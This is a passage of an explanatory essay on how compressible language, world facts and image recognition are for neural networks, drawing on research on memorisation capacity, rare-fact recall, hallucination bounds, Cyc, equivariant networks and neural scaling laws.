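If English is easier for GPT-2 than a version with almost the same description length, the difference must come from how GPT-2 learns and predicts. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), by coauthors of the original study, suggests that one cause is a bias toward information locality. Words that help to predict each other tend to be close together in real languages, so a model with this bias has an advantage. The article also mentions an experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. This suggests that how hard a language is for people to learn is also a poor measure of its description length.

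### Prediction and explanation

Norvig describes three theories of how many handshakes take place when the US Supreme Court meets and every justice shakes hands with every other. One calculates the number for n justices as n(n − 1)/2, another adds up each justice's handshakes with more junior colleagues, and the third is a table of answers for zero to nine justices. All three make the same predictions for up to nine justices, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the court unless Congress added a tenth, which the table doesn't cover.

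A language model that handles new sentences well must do more than look up old ones. But its success alone doesn't show whether it uses a short grammar, thousands of constructions or a mixture of the two. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that complex problems usually have many different models that predict about equally well.

Prediction matters even when the goal is explanation. If a theory of grammar isn't tested on how well it predicts what people say, it needs some other test, such as whether speakers find a sentence acceptable. But Norvig notes that speakers disagree with each other about many sentences, and sometimes with their own earlier judgements.

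Large collections of observations can also lead to short laws. Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* points out that bee scientists did collect such records, including a day-by-day account of one bee's life, to find out how bees navigate and divide their work. A reader added that Kepler found his laws in Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets. A language model that predicts well is more like Brahe's records than Kepler's laws, because someone still has to find the short description, if there is one. Researchers have found short descriptions for a few narrow tasks, such as choosing "Mary" over "John", but not for the grammar of a whole language.

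## Facts about the world

Recalling facts, such as birthdays, addresses and who wrote which book, is the task most likely to have no short algorithm. It is hard to imagine a rule that produces a stranger's date of birth, whereas someone may still find a shorter grammar of English.

### A million birthdays

If n facts each have m equally likely values and are independent of each other, there are mⁿ possible lists of answers. Every list needs its own description, so a typical one takes about

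log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m

bits. As with the random tables at the start, almost no list has a much shorter description.

If we leave out 29 February, a birthday has 365 possible values and takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.51 bits. The birthdays of a million people, listed in a fixed order, take about 8.5 million bits, or just over a megabyte. Allowing one birthday in ten to be wrong only reduces this to about 7.2 million bits, whereas one line of code was enough to get 95% of the altered addition table right.

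Some birthdays are more common than others, but this barely helps compress a list of them. If births were 10% more frequent in one half of the year than in the other, the best code would save less than 0.002 bits per person. Birthdays are random in much the same way as dice rolls, so a list of them almost certainly has no short description.

### What correlations save

Many facts are easier to guess than birthdays. Suppose a million people come in equal numbers from 200 countries. Listing their countries takes 7.6 million bits. If guessing from surnames gives the right country 80% of the time, and the exceptions are spread evenly over the other countries, correcting the guesses takes about 2.25 bits per person. A table linking 10,000 surnames to countries adds 76,000 bits, so the whole description is less than a third as long as the plain list.

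Events can also link many facts. About 1,500 people died when the Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, and that one date gives the day of death for nearly all of them, although recording who was on board takes more bits. Other links only narrow the range of possible answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. Most plausible answers lie between 1500 and 2025, but choosing among those roughly 500 years still takes about nine bits.

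Addresses are partly predictable. House numbers follow a pattern along each street, but you can't infer from the pattern which family lives at number 12. In all these examples, correlations make the list several times shorter, but the rest still has to be listed.

### How much a network can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of random facts a network can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These facts come to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The biographies also mentioned the city where each person worked, but the employer determined the city, so it added no bits.

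They trained transformers with between one million and 500 million parameters on these biographies, then used the loss on names and facts to work out how much each network must have stored. When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored about 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3, whatever their depth or width. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a network would need 34 billion parameters to store the birthdays of eight billion people, not including their names.

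Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small networks on random sequences of 64 tokens and counted every bit by which a trained network shortened the sequences. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also had to learn English sentences, which did not count towards their total, and to link each fact to a name across varied wording. In many of Morris and colleagues' runs, the network also saw each sequence far more than 1,000 times. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two results.

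Neither experiment can show whether real facts are compressible, because the researchers generated data with no pattern to find. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on web text, the networks memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. With more text than they could memorise, the networks memorised less and learned more patterns that also applied to new text. A network with limited space therefore seems to learn shorter descriptions where the data allow them.

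### Rare facts in language models

Real facts differ greatly in how often they appear in training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

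To test whether rare questions are just harder, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the removal. The researchers also extrapolated the trend across model sizes and estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions. Letting the model look up a relevant passage worked much better.

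Li's 2026 test has 1,400 questions on increasingly obscure facts, such as the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 models with published sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. The test's design partly builds in this steady rise, because Li sorted the questions by how large a model had to be to answer them and gave each level equal weight. Making the Zipf list of a million items ten times longer gives a matching gain, but the match is weak evidence for this reason.

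Researchers have estimated that the number of parameters a model needs to reach a given score on reasoning benchmarks halves every three and a half months. If the same were true of facts, models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 points a month on Li's test of obscure facts. They gained 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this difference if reasoning has shorter solutions that better training can find and obscure facts do not. But Li excluded questions that a model could answer by inference, so the result doesn't show what share of knowledge is incompressible.

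A model can also give a wrong answer about a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to answer ordinary questions about roughly 30% of them when they didn't reason first.

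The gap between storing facts and recalling them was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It could directly recall 63% of the stored rare facts and 85% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning before answering raised recall of the rare facts by 20 points. Kandpal and colleagues' estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters now looks far too high, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Li's questions cover rarer facts than Calderon and colleagues tested.

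### Facts that appear only once

More storage won't help a model learn an arbitrary fact that never appears in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to set a lower limit on how often a model makes false statements.

The argument builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a sample are about people who appear in it only once, then about 20% of further statements will be about people who do not appear in it at all. A model trained to imitate the text will state birthdays for such people about as often as the text does, but it has no information about the dates, so it will nearly always be wrong. The researchers can therefore estimate how many facts are missing from the sample by counting the facts that appear once, which they call singletons.

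For questions whose answers are random and independent, they proved that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of singletons among the N training examples, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is (a calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur). If s = 20%, E = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

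The easiest way for a model to escape the bound is to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for base models, which are trained only to imitate text. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise gives that answer never makes a false statement, but it is not calibrated in their sense. They blame the errors that survive later training largely on benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

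Another objection is that real facts are often neither random nor independent. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), already excluded facts that one can check systematically, such as sums. The bound also doesn't cover failures to recall facts that a model has stored, which seem to cause many of the errors that Calderon and colleagues found.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) includes a more optimistic result that, for any countable collection of possible languages, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors as it sees more and more examples. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the algorithm has unlimited examples and only has to produce valid new sentences, not match how common each one is.

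The theorem assumes that facts are arbitrary, so it isn't evidence that they are. It also concerns missing data, not the length of a solution, since a network of unlimited size would make the same errors.

### Writing common sense by hand

Other knowledge is so obvious that people rarely state it. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write this common sense down in formal logic. Programs of the time worked within a narrow subject and failed outside it, and adding knowledge to them was slow. Lenat and two colleagues called these problems "brittleness and knowledge acquisition bottlenecks" in the title of an early paper, which *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) cites.

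One of Cyc's entries states that people stop buying things once they die. The survey *Natural Language Processing* (2012) reports that Cyc had taken 600 person-years of work over 17 years, and that Lenat hoped to reach 10 million entries within another year by letting the public contribute. *Natural Language Processing with Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) reports that OpenCyc, a free version, had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts.

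The Cyc project continues, but the *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) concluded that after about 35 years it had not produced a generally useful source of common sense. Little more can be said about how well Cyc works. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes other researchers' complaint that nobody had systematically described and evaluated it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) points out that commercial databases such as Google's knowledge graph have mostly recorded facts about particular people, places and things rather than common sense.

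Cyc's history suggests that common sense doesn't fit into a few thousand rules, since a large team looked for general principles for decades and kept adding entries. But the number of entries is a poor measure of how many rules the task requires. For example, the entry that dead people don't buy things follows from the more general one that dead people don't do anything, so a shorter list might cover the same facts.

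Cyc may also have been too small. If each OpenCyc fact names two concepts and a relation, it takes about 54 bits to store. All two million facts then take about 110 million bits, or 14 megabytes. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, a network with 55 million parameters could store that much, and current language models are thousands of times larger.

Cyc's method is another possible cause. The 2018 concept paper blames the rigidity of logic, because questions in ordinary language never quite match Cyc's precise symbols. It adds that developers found a large system of handmade concepts hard to understand and use. Language models are larger than Cyc, learn automatically and use probabilities instead of strict rules, so their success doesn't show which of these Cyc lacked most.

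### Must a model of the world be huge?

Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, argues that any capable AI must contain a vast and largely unreadable model of the world. If programmers wrote facts such as "tyres are usually black" into the code, the code would be enormous, because there are many kinds of tyre, some are not black, and muddy ones don't look black. If a learning algorithm had to discover these facts instead, the algorithm might be short and clear, but what it learned would be just as large and would have no labels. Byrnes notes that GPT-3 came from a simple learning algorithm.

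Participants in this and an earlier online discussion disagreed about how unreadable such a model must be. One pointed to large programs that people wrote and can still understand, including a game engine, an epidemic simulator and the software Pixar uses to draw its films. These are good examples of complicated systems with readable rules, but Pixar's software contains the rules of optics, and artists have to supply the shape and colour of every object.

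Another reply was that a learning algorithm could store its knowledge in a known format. People could then understand how the system forms and uses beliefs, even if it had a billion of them. This would make the model easier to inspect without making it shorter. Legg's theorem, which someone also cited as proof that good predictors must be complex, doesn't apply to a predictor for a single world.

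The most direct objection to the claim about size is that a system might derive facts about tyres from chemistry instead of storing them. Chemistry can explain why rubber that contains soot is black, but using it to derive the fact that manufacturers add soot, or the American custom of not wearing white after Labor Day, would take an enormous calculation.

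## Recognising objects in images

To name the objects in a photograph, a program has to know thousands of arbitrary facts, such as what a puffin or a fire hydrant looks like. But images also have symmetries, much as the table for modular addition does. A puffin is still a puffin ten pixels further to the left, so the program can use the same description at every position.

### Sharing weights across positions

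Suppose a network Φ turns an image x into a list of numbers, and T is a transformation such as shifting the image. The network is invariant to T if its output stays the same, so that Φ(Tx) = Φ(x). Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, use a more general property, equivariance:

Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x),

where T′ is a matching transformation of the output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ changes nothing. A program that names an animal should be invariant to shifts, while one that draws an outline around it should be equivariant, because the outline has to move with the animal. Early layers also need equivariance. If they discarded the positions of eyes and noses, later layers couldn't tell whether these formed a face.

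Convolutional networks have equivariance to shifts built in. Each layer slides small grids of weights (filters) across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at every position. Using the same weights everywhere, or weight sharing, saves a great deal of space. Take a layer that receives and produces 64 numbers at each point of a 32 × 32 grid. With 3 × 3 filters, it has

3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864

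weights. A fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, would have (32 × 32 × 64)², or about 4.3 billion.

The convolution is about 117,000 times smaller. Symmetry accounts for a factor of 1,024, because 1,024 positions share the same weights. The remaining factor of about 114 comes from using nine neighbouring positions instead of all 1,024, which assumes that nearby points matter most.

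Cohen and Welling extended weight sharing to quarter turns and mirror images by applying each filter in four or eight orientations. They used fewer filters to keep the number of parameters about the same. On randomly rotated handwritten digits, sharing filters across quarter turns reduced the error rate from 5.03% to 2.28%. A version that discarded the orientation after every layer had an error rate of 3.21%, which is consistent with later layers needing that information.

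Their method also cut the error rate of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The objects are mostly upright, so the task as a whole is not symmetric under rotation, but edges and textures occur in many orientations.

### Rotated copies in trained networks

Networks also develop symmetries that nobody built in. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, examined InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They found neurons that each detect curves in one of ten orientations. When they rotated an image that activated one of these neurons, the others fired in turn.

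The weights connecting such neurons rotate too. A curve detector in one layer receives positive weights from detectors of the same orientation in the layer before, and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. In the middle layers, mirrored pairs are more common. For example, one neuron detects dog heads facing left, another detects those facing right, and a later neuron combines them to detect both.

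One template and ten angles are enough to describe all the curve detectors in InceptionV1, much as a short rule generates the patterns in Othello-GPT. But the symmetry in the network is only approximate, and some families have missing members.

### Built-in symmetry in large networks

A network without built-in symmetry can learn it through data augmentation, which means training on shifted, rotated or otherwise altered copies of the examples. Many developers now prefer this approach. Vision transformers, the dominant design for images, cut an image into patches and have little geometric symmetry built in. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, note that AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, also dropped the strict symmetry of its predecessor.

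Their own experiments used three-dimensional shapes made of points. A small transformer learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of size from a few altered copies of each shape, but it did poorly with stretching and shearing. Attention compares points using products of their coordinates, which rotation can leave unchanged. In the trained network, the attention between points hardly changed when the shape turned. The network therefore seems to have learned a compact way to ignore rotation instead of memorising each orientation.

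Building the symmetry into the model can still save computation. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict the motion of colliding objects. The equivariant transformer, which had the symmetry built in, had about half the loss of the ordinary one at every training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Its advantage was larger when there was little data, but data augmentation removed that additional advantage when training was long enough.

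Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that networks with built-in rotation symmetry had an advantage that grew with scale when predicting the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Ten times as much computation reduced the error by about 28% in a network without the symmetry and by about 60% in the most elaborate design with it. The designs also differ in other ways, and molecules have more exact symmetries than photographs do.

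The best evidence for photographs comes from Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*. They made half the layers of a large vision transformer equivariant to quarter turns and reflections, which divides the number of weights in those layers by about eight. This shrank the whole network from 632 million parameters to 356 million and cut its computation to 61% of the original. It reached 85.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.6% for the ordinary version. In a smaller network, removing the same weights without enforcing the symmetry lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 82.4%. The symmetry therefore seems to help beyond making the network smaller.

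But with enough data, a network can learn much of this symmetry by itself. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) reports that an ordinary vision transformer did much worse than equivariant ones when trained on a tenth of a dataset, but about as well when trained on all of it.

Rotation is also only partly a symmetry of the task. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and most photographs have a clear top and bottom. Nordström and colleagues' best network could use a photograph's orientation because its later layers were not equivariant. A fully invariant version scored slightly lower, at 84.7%, but its score did not drop when they rotated the test photographs, while the ordinary transformer's dropped by 12.6 points. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) found strong departures from exact symmetry in every benchmark dataset it tested.

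### Rare objects and rare views

Symmetry doesn't determine which objects exist. Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014) show in *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories* that windows and people are very common in SUN, a large collection of labelled scenes, while coffins and ziggurats are rare. The same pattern appears within categories. They recorded which marked points on buses and people were visible in each photograph, and found a few common combinations and many rare ones.

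They then built detectors from templates, each describing how the edges of an object are typically arranged in one kind of view. Average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects without false alarms, rose from 28.1% with six templates per category to 35.7% with 50. A few templates were enough for cars, but detectors for cats were still improving at 50.

This doesn't rule out a description of a cat that is shorter than a long list of views. Templates are a limited way to describe objects, and a model of a cat's skeleton might cover many poses at once. The templates also worked much better when they could share training photographs, so even rare views have a lot in common with others.

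The number of categories depends on how finely people divide the world. The *LVIS* (2019) project labelled more than 1,000 kinds of object in 164,000 photographs, and kept finding new rare kinds as it labelled more photographs. *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels* (2022) gives the final count as 1,203. An earlier project had labelled the same photographs with only 80 kinds.

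In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Van Horn and Perona (2017) measured the tail for birds, using nearly three million photographs from eBird. The number of photographs of the i-th most photographed species was roughly proportional to i^−0.35 for the common species and i^−1.71 for the rarer ones. Among the rarer species, each tenfold extension of the species list adds only about a fifth as many photographs as the one before. Under Zipf's law, each extension would add the same number. A program could therefore leave out the rarest birds with little loss of overall accuracy, and with less loss than a language model would have from leaving out rare words.

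Van Horn and Perona trained a network to identify 1,000 species in photographs, starting from one already trained on ImageNet. It identified 33.2% of test photographs correctly when it had ten training photographs of each species, and 71.5% when it had 100. Increasing the number from ten to 10,000 for ten of the species raised accuracy on the other 990 only from 33.2% to 34.8%. Van Horn and Perona concluded that almost no knowledge transferred from common species to rare ones.

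Another of their results, however, suggests that describing another bird species doesn't mean starting from nothing, because birds have a lot in common. They trained a network on 1,000 photographs of each of 100 species and ten of each of the other 900. When they allowed only the 900 rare species as answers, accuracy on those species rose from 35% to 50.9%. The network had learned features that helped it tell rare birds apart, but it often mistook them for common ones.

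### When memorising pays

Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that long tails can force an accurate learner to memorise single examples. He counts an example's label as memorised if the learner gives that label after training on the full dataset but would be unlikely to give it if that example were left out.

Suppose photographs fall into ten equally common categories. Half show familiar views that any network learns. The other half are spread evenly over 10,000 rare subtypes, so each subtype accounts for one photograph in 20,000. Nothing learned about one subtype helps to predict the category of another. A training set of 20,000 photographs contains, on average, one photograph of each rare subtype. By chance, about 3,680 subtypes will be missing, another 3,680 will appear once and the remaining 2,640 more than once.

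A network that memorises every subtype it sees guesses only on subtypes missing from its training set, which make up 18.4% of new photographs. It gets nine in ten of those wrong, so its error rate is 16.6%. If it ignores subtypes that appear only once in the training set, it has to guess on another 18.4% of new photographs, and its error rate doubles to 33.1%.

Some of the photographs that appear unique will be mislabelled or so odd that nothing like them turns up again. The network can't distinguish these from the useful ones. Memorising them does little harm, because few new photographs resemble them, so the best policy is to memorise every photograph that appears unique.

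Storing the labels of the 3,680 single photographs takes about 12,000 bits, and recognising each subtype in a new photograph takes more. But the example assumes that subtypes are arbitrary, much as Kalai and colleagues' theorem assumes that facts are. If most rare buses look enough like ordinary buses, a network can classify them without being trained on them. Memorising single examples was far from the best method in Zhu and colleagues' experiment on cars, where templates made from a single photograph had an average precision of 25%, which rose to 42% after each was retrained on the 50 most similar photographs.

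Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Retraining a network once for every photograph removed would take too long, so they trained many networks on random parts of the data. They then compared the networks trained with each photograph to those trained without it, to estimate whether the networks had memorised its label and whether it changed their predictions on particular test photographs. Some memorised examples were outliers or had wrong labels, but others substantially improved accuracy on test photographs that looked similar.

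These experiments support the theory, but they don't show that most memorised examples are useful. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that the measure of memorisation doesn't distinguish useful examples from useless or mislabelled ones, and that many memorised examples don't noticeably affect any test example. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), finds it unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

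Memorised examples can also help with images outside their own subtype. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can combine rare features it has memorised to handle combinations it has never seen. A list of n features could then cover far more than n kinds of image.

### Running graphics backwards

A simple program that draws images by following rays of light from the camera to the objects in a scene can fit on a page. Recognition might seem to need only this program and an instruction to find the scene that would produce a given photograph. Some researchers therefore treat vision as inverse graphics.

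The search takes far too long if the program tries every combination. Testing a single shape in about 23,000 orientations, 1,024 positions and ten sizes, with light from 100 directions, would mean drawing about 24 billion images, and a second object would square that number. A fast recogniser needs shortcuts that the drawing program never uses, just as the transformers needed shortcuts to infer missing cells in rule 30.

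Even with unlimited time, a recogniser could not rely on the drawing program alone, because the program doesn't contain the objects' shapes or information about which scenes are likely. A nearby toy car and a distant real one can produce the same image, so the recogniser also needs some information about where people put toys and cars.

Inverse graphics has worked best where the range of shapes is narrow or there are many views of one scene. In 1999, Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter reconstructed three-dimensional faces from single photographs. They used a model built from laser scans of 200 heads, so the knowledge of what faces look like came from the scans and not from the laws of optics. Neural radiance fields, introduced in 2020, reconstruct a scene from dozens of photographs by adjusting a network until the images it produces match the photographs. The network can then produce views of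 the scene from new angles, but it doesn't identify the objects in it.

### What remains after symmetry

Shifts, quarter turns and reflections act on the image itself, so a network can allow for them whatever the image shows. Walking round a bus is different, because a photograph of the front doesn't show the back. A three-dimensional model of the bus could replace a long list of views, but the program would need another model for a ziggurat, and a model of a cat would also have to describe how cats move.

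Position and pose therefore add little to the length of a good description, but the catalogue of things to recognise may add a lot. Van Horn and Perona estimate that someone might want a program to recognise tens of millions of categories. If describing each one in terms of common shapes, colours and textures took only 100 bits, which is a guess, the catalogue would take billions of bits. Similarities between categories would shorten it, since a program that already describes other seabirds needs fewer bits for a puffin, though it still needs some for the orange bill.

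## What power-law scaling says about the structure of the target

Nobody has written out the full catalogue of things that people can recognise, or all the facts and phrases that a language model uses, so we can only guess how long these lists are. Some researchers have looked for indirect evidence in the way networks improve as they get larger. Over a wide range of sizes, the loss of a well-trained network falls along a curve called a power law:

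L(N) = E + A/N^α,

where N is the number of parameters and A is a constant. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the network gets, because the data are partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how fast the rest, the excess loss, shrinks. A similar formula describes how loss falls with the amount of training data.

By 2020, researchers had measured exponents of about 0.5 for image classifiers but only 0.076 for language models. With an exponent of 0.08, doubling the number of parameters removes about 5% of the excess loss. Halving the excess loss takes about 5,800 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.08)).

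We would expect such slow, steady progress if language consisted largely of rare cases that a network has to learn one by one, but other kinds of target can produce the same curve.

### A long list of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, attribute the curve to a long tail of separate skills, which they call quanta. They assume that a network either has a quantum or lacks it. A quantum might be a single fact or an algorithm such as addition. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the k-th quantum occurs with frequency proportional to k^−(α+1).

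A network that has learned the first n quanta still predicts badly whenever the text calls for a later one. If each missing quantum costs the same amount of loss when it comes up, the excess loss is proportional to the total frequency of the missing quanta:

Σ k^−(α+1) over all k > n ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α/α.

The excess loss therefore falls as n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the excess loss also falls as N^−α.

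With α = 0.08, the frequencies fall only slightly faster than under Zipf's law. The thousand most common quanta would account for about 45% of all uses, the first million for 68% and the first billion for 82%.

The exponent for data is smaller. Suppose a network needs some fixed number of examples of a quantum to learn it. With D training examples, the rarest quantum it can learn has a frequency proportional to 1/D, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

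Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. Each input contains 100 random bits and a marker that indicates one subtask. Each subtask is to determine whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 0.4. Choosing three bits out of 100 takes about 17 bits of information, so the whole target is a list of 500 such choices, or roughly 8,700 bits.

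Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, roughly following a power law. The exponents matched the theory only roughly. The theory predicted an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but the measured exponent was about 0.45, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected.

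The experiment shows that a long tail of skills can produce a power law. To look for quanta in language, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia language model predicted confidently. For each token, they calculated a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss on that token. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network, so the researchers clustered the tokens by gradient. Many clusters made sense. In one, the model was continuing numbered sequences.

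Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, so the theory predicts that the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to about k^−1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The same method gave −1.1 on the artificial task, where the true value was −1.4. The cluster sizes are therefore compatible with the theory, but also with quite different values of α.

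### Approximating a smooth function

A network could also produce a power law without learning any separate skills. A photograph has millions of pixel values, but natural photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as the angle of the light or the pose of an animal, so they lie near a surface with fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) suggests that the target is a smooth function on such a surface and that larger networks approximate it in finer detail.

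In one dimension, this is like approximating a curve with N straight segments. The gap between a smooth curve and a segment of length s is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. In d dimensions, it takes N = s^−d pieces of width s to cover the surface. This gives s = N^(−1/d) and

L − E ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

The usual loss for networks that output probabilities behaves the same way, because it grows with the square of the error when close to the best possible prediction. An exponent of 0.08 then means that the manifold has about 50 dimensions.

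Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, apply the argument to training data. With D training examples, the distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the network interpolates over shorter distances. The exponent for data is again about 4/d.

A target that produces this curve can have a very short description. The function y = x² takes a few characters to write, but approximating it with straight segments gives a perfect power law. Doubling the number of segments always makes the squared error 16 times smaller, and no finite number of segments gives the exact function.

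Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training networks to imitate other networks, which had random parameters and between 2 and 19 inputs. Their estimate of d, based on the spacing between the trained networks' internal states, was close to 4/α. Small networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs also fitted the theory well, though Bahri and colleagues found the relationship less clear on standard image collections.

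The theory fit language poorly. For a small GPT-2 model, Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 dimensions, while the scaling exponent implied about 53. The theory allows this mismatch because loss can fall faster than N^(−4/d) if the target has extra structure, but this flexibility also makes the theory hard to refute. Their method of measuring d is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

The exponent can stay the same when the target gets longer. Sharma and Kaplan summed two or three unrelated functions of three inputs each and found about the same exponent as for one function alone. A network can learn each function separately, so adding functions raises the loss at every network size without changing how fast the loss falls as the network grows.

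Bahri and colleagues instead changed the task by merging the 100 categories of an image collection into broader groups, and the exponent for data did not visibly change. Adding noise to the images had a strong effect on the exponent. This suggests that the exponent for an image classifier depends more on the images than on the categories the network must assign to them.

### The effect of irreducible loss

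The figures of 5,800 times and 50 dimensions both assume an exponent near 0.08, which is probably too low. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, point out that some earlier measurements, including the one for Pythia, left out the irreducible loss E. A curve that levels off above zero then looks like a much slower power law. Including E nearly doubled Pythia's exponent and cut the fit error almost tenfold.

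They also refitted data from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which compared language models of many sizes. They estimated an exponent of about 0.35 for parameters and an irreducible loss of 1.82. According to this fit, going from 100 million to 10 billion parameters with unlimited data reduces the excess loss by 80% but the total loss by only 24%. Ignoring the irreducible loss would give an exponent of 0.06 from the same two points.

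With an exponent of 0.35, halving the excess loss takes only about seven times as many quanta. The thousand most common quanta would account for about 93% of uses instead of 45%, so the rarer ones would matter much less. The manifold would have about 11 dimensions, even further below the 90 or more that Sharma and Kaplan measured.

The true exponent is hard to estimate because nobody can observe E directly. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla formula, which adds separate terms for parameters and data, fits less well than other methods. The value of 0.35 is therefore only a rough estimate.

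### Predicting the exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., 2026) predicts the exponent for training data from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as the number n of preceding tokens grows, which follows n^−γ. The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which the paper describes as n^−β.

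A model can learn to use distant tokens only if its training text is long enough to reveal the link. In a text of P tokens, random fluctuations have a size of about P^(−1/2). A link at distance n stands out from them if n^−β is larger, so the greatest useful distance is about

n* = P^(1/(2β)).

If the model quickly learns to make good use of all the tokens within this distance, its excess loss is mostly the uncertainty that remains at n*:

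L − E ∝ (n*)^−γ = P^(−γ/(2β)).

They tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Extra text needed to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 42 times |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 140 times |

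The losses of transformers trained on these texts fell at close to the predicted rates, which is impressive because the formula has no adjustable numbers. However, Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, since most long contexts occur too rarely to count. The prediction therefore partly depends on the networks, although several network designs gave similar values of γ.

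The test's short range is a bigger limitation. Even with the largest training sets, the useful distance was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current models can process more than 100,000 tokens at once, and the same law may not hold at that scale.

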